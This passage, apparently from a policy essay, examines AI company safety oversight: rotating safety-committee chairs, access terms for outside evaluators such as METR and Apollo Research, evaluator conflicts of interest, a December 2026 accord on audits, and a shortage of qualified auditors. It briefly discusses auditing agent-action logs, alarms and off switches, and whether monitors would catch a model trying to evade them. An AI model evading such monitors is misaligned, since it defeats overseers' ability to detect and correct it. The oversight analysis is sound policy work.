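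OpenAI has also tried rotating the leaders of its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that judges which safeguards a model needs. Each leader serves a one-year term. A spokesperson told Obsolete in 2025 that this was meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. The first chair under this system, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at the company for five years. A planned handover lets the old leader train the next one, which may not happen after a sudden resignation. But a leader who must step down after a year has little time to build the influence needed to delay a launch, and OpenAI's management can overrule the group anyway. OpenAI has published no evidence on whether rotation improved its decisions.

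### Evaluators from outside

External evaluators provide a check that remains when a company's own staff leave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that other industries already use auditors who examine confidential information and publish conclusions outsiders can rely on.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access, and six METR employees now have office space and company hardware there. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the other two, Anthropic can remove narrowly defined confidential details, but evaluators can publicly object when it does.

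OpenAI's terms are tighter. According to thezvi, Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, but it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves the evaluators' team members and limits whom they may interview. In a post quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Mikita Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If safety staff are afraid, these terms will do little to help them.

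Evaluators are short of time too. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Another problem is that evaluators often sign contracts with the companies they assess. An evaluator that depends on one company's fees has a reason to soften its criticism. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan called these contracts a possible conflict of interest. In September 2026 California passed laws to set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators, but companies can still choose which evaluators to hire.

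### The commitment of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced dates for carrying out its Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December each would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to check the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

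Four weeks is too short to recruit and train a new safety team. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can meet the deadline by naming people they already employ. This may make responsibilities clearer, but it adds no staff. SpaceX has more to do because it owns xAI, which reported only four safety staff in 2025.

The auditors will be harder to find. If each of the six companies took in as many METR staff as Anthropic has, METR would need 36 people, and it had 35 in August. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, reports that METR was offering up to $503,000 a year and still couldn't hire enough researchers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to become many times larger, but that people were the real limit. Earlier, a METR staff member had thought companies' reluctance to share information was a bigger limit than METR's capacity.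 As companies share more, the shortage of auditors matters more.

Proposed laws would add to the demand. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months and a yearly audit. Irwin quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, as saying that very few people can answer the technical questions. Nat Purser of AVERI thought the problem could be overcome with a concerted effort. Representative Sara Jacobs is working on a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while the private organisations grow.

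The obvious recruits for independent evaluation already work on safety inside AI companies, as Joe Benton did before moving to METR, so each hire leaves a vacancy there. Many also own shares in a former employer, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. The people with the most relevant experience may therefore have to sell their shares or evaluate a rival's models.

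Auditors from accounting or security firms could do part of the job. They can check whether a company records its agents' actions, whether alarms reach a person, and whether the off switch works. Such checks would have been useful at OpenAI. But a specialist is needed to judge whether the alarms would detect a model that was trying to avoid them. Anthropic is already working with the consultancy Accenture as well as METR, so companies may divide the work this way. The danger is that a company passes the ordinary audit and presents it as proof that its alarms would detect such a model.

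The internal teams are more certain to exist than to have influence. Under the Accord, companies should "empower" a team to make sure controls work and problems get fixed, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The team and the auditors should report to an independent board committee, which lets them bypass a manager who wants to launch. But the agreement has no legal weight, although President Trump called it "morally binding", as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It also doesn't require a company to delay a release when the team objects.

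Some evidence from banks suggests that a risk team's status matters. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, including how senior and well paid the chief risk officer was. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. The study can't prove that giving risk officers more power caused the better results, because the banks that did so may already have been more cautious. Still, it is a reason to check the rank of each new team's leader and how often the board committee sides with the team when a launch is at stake.
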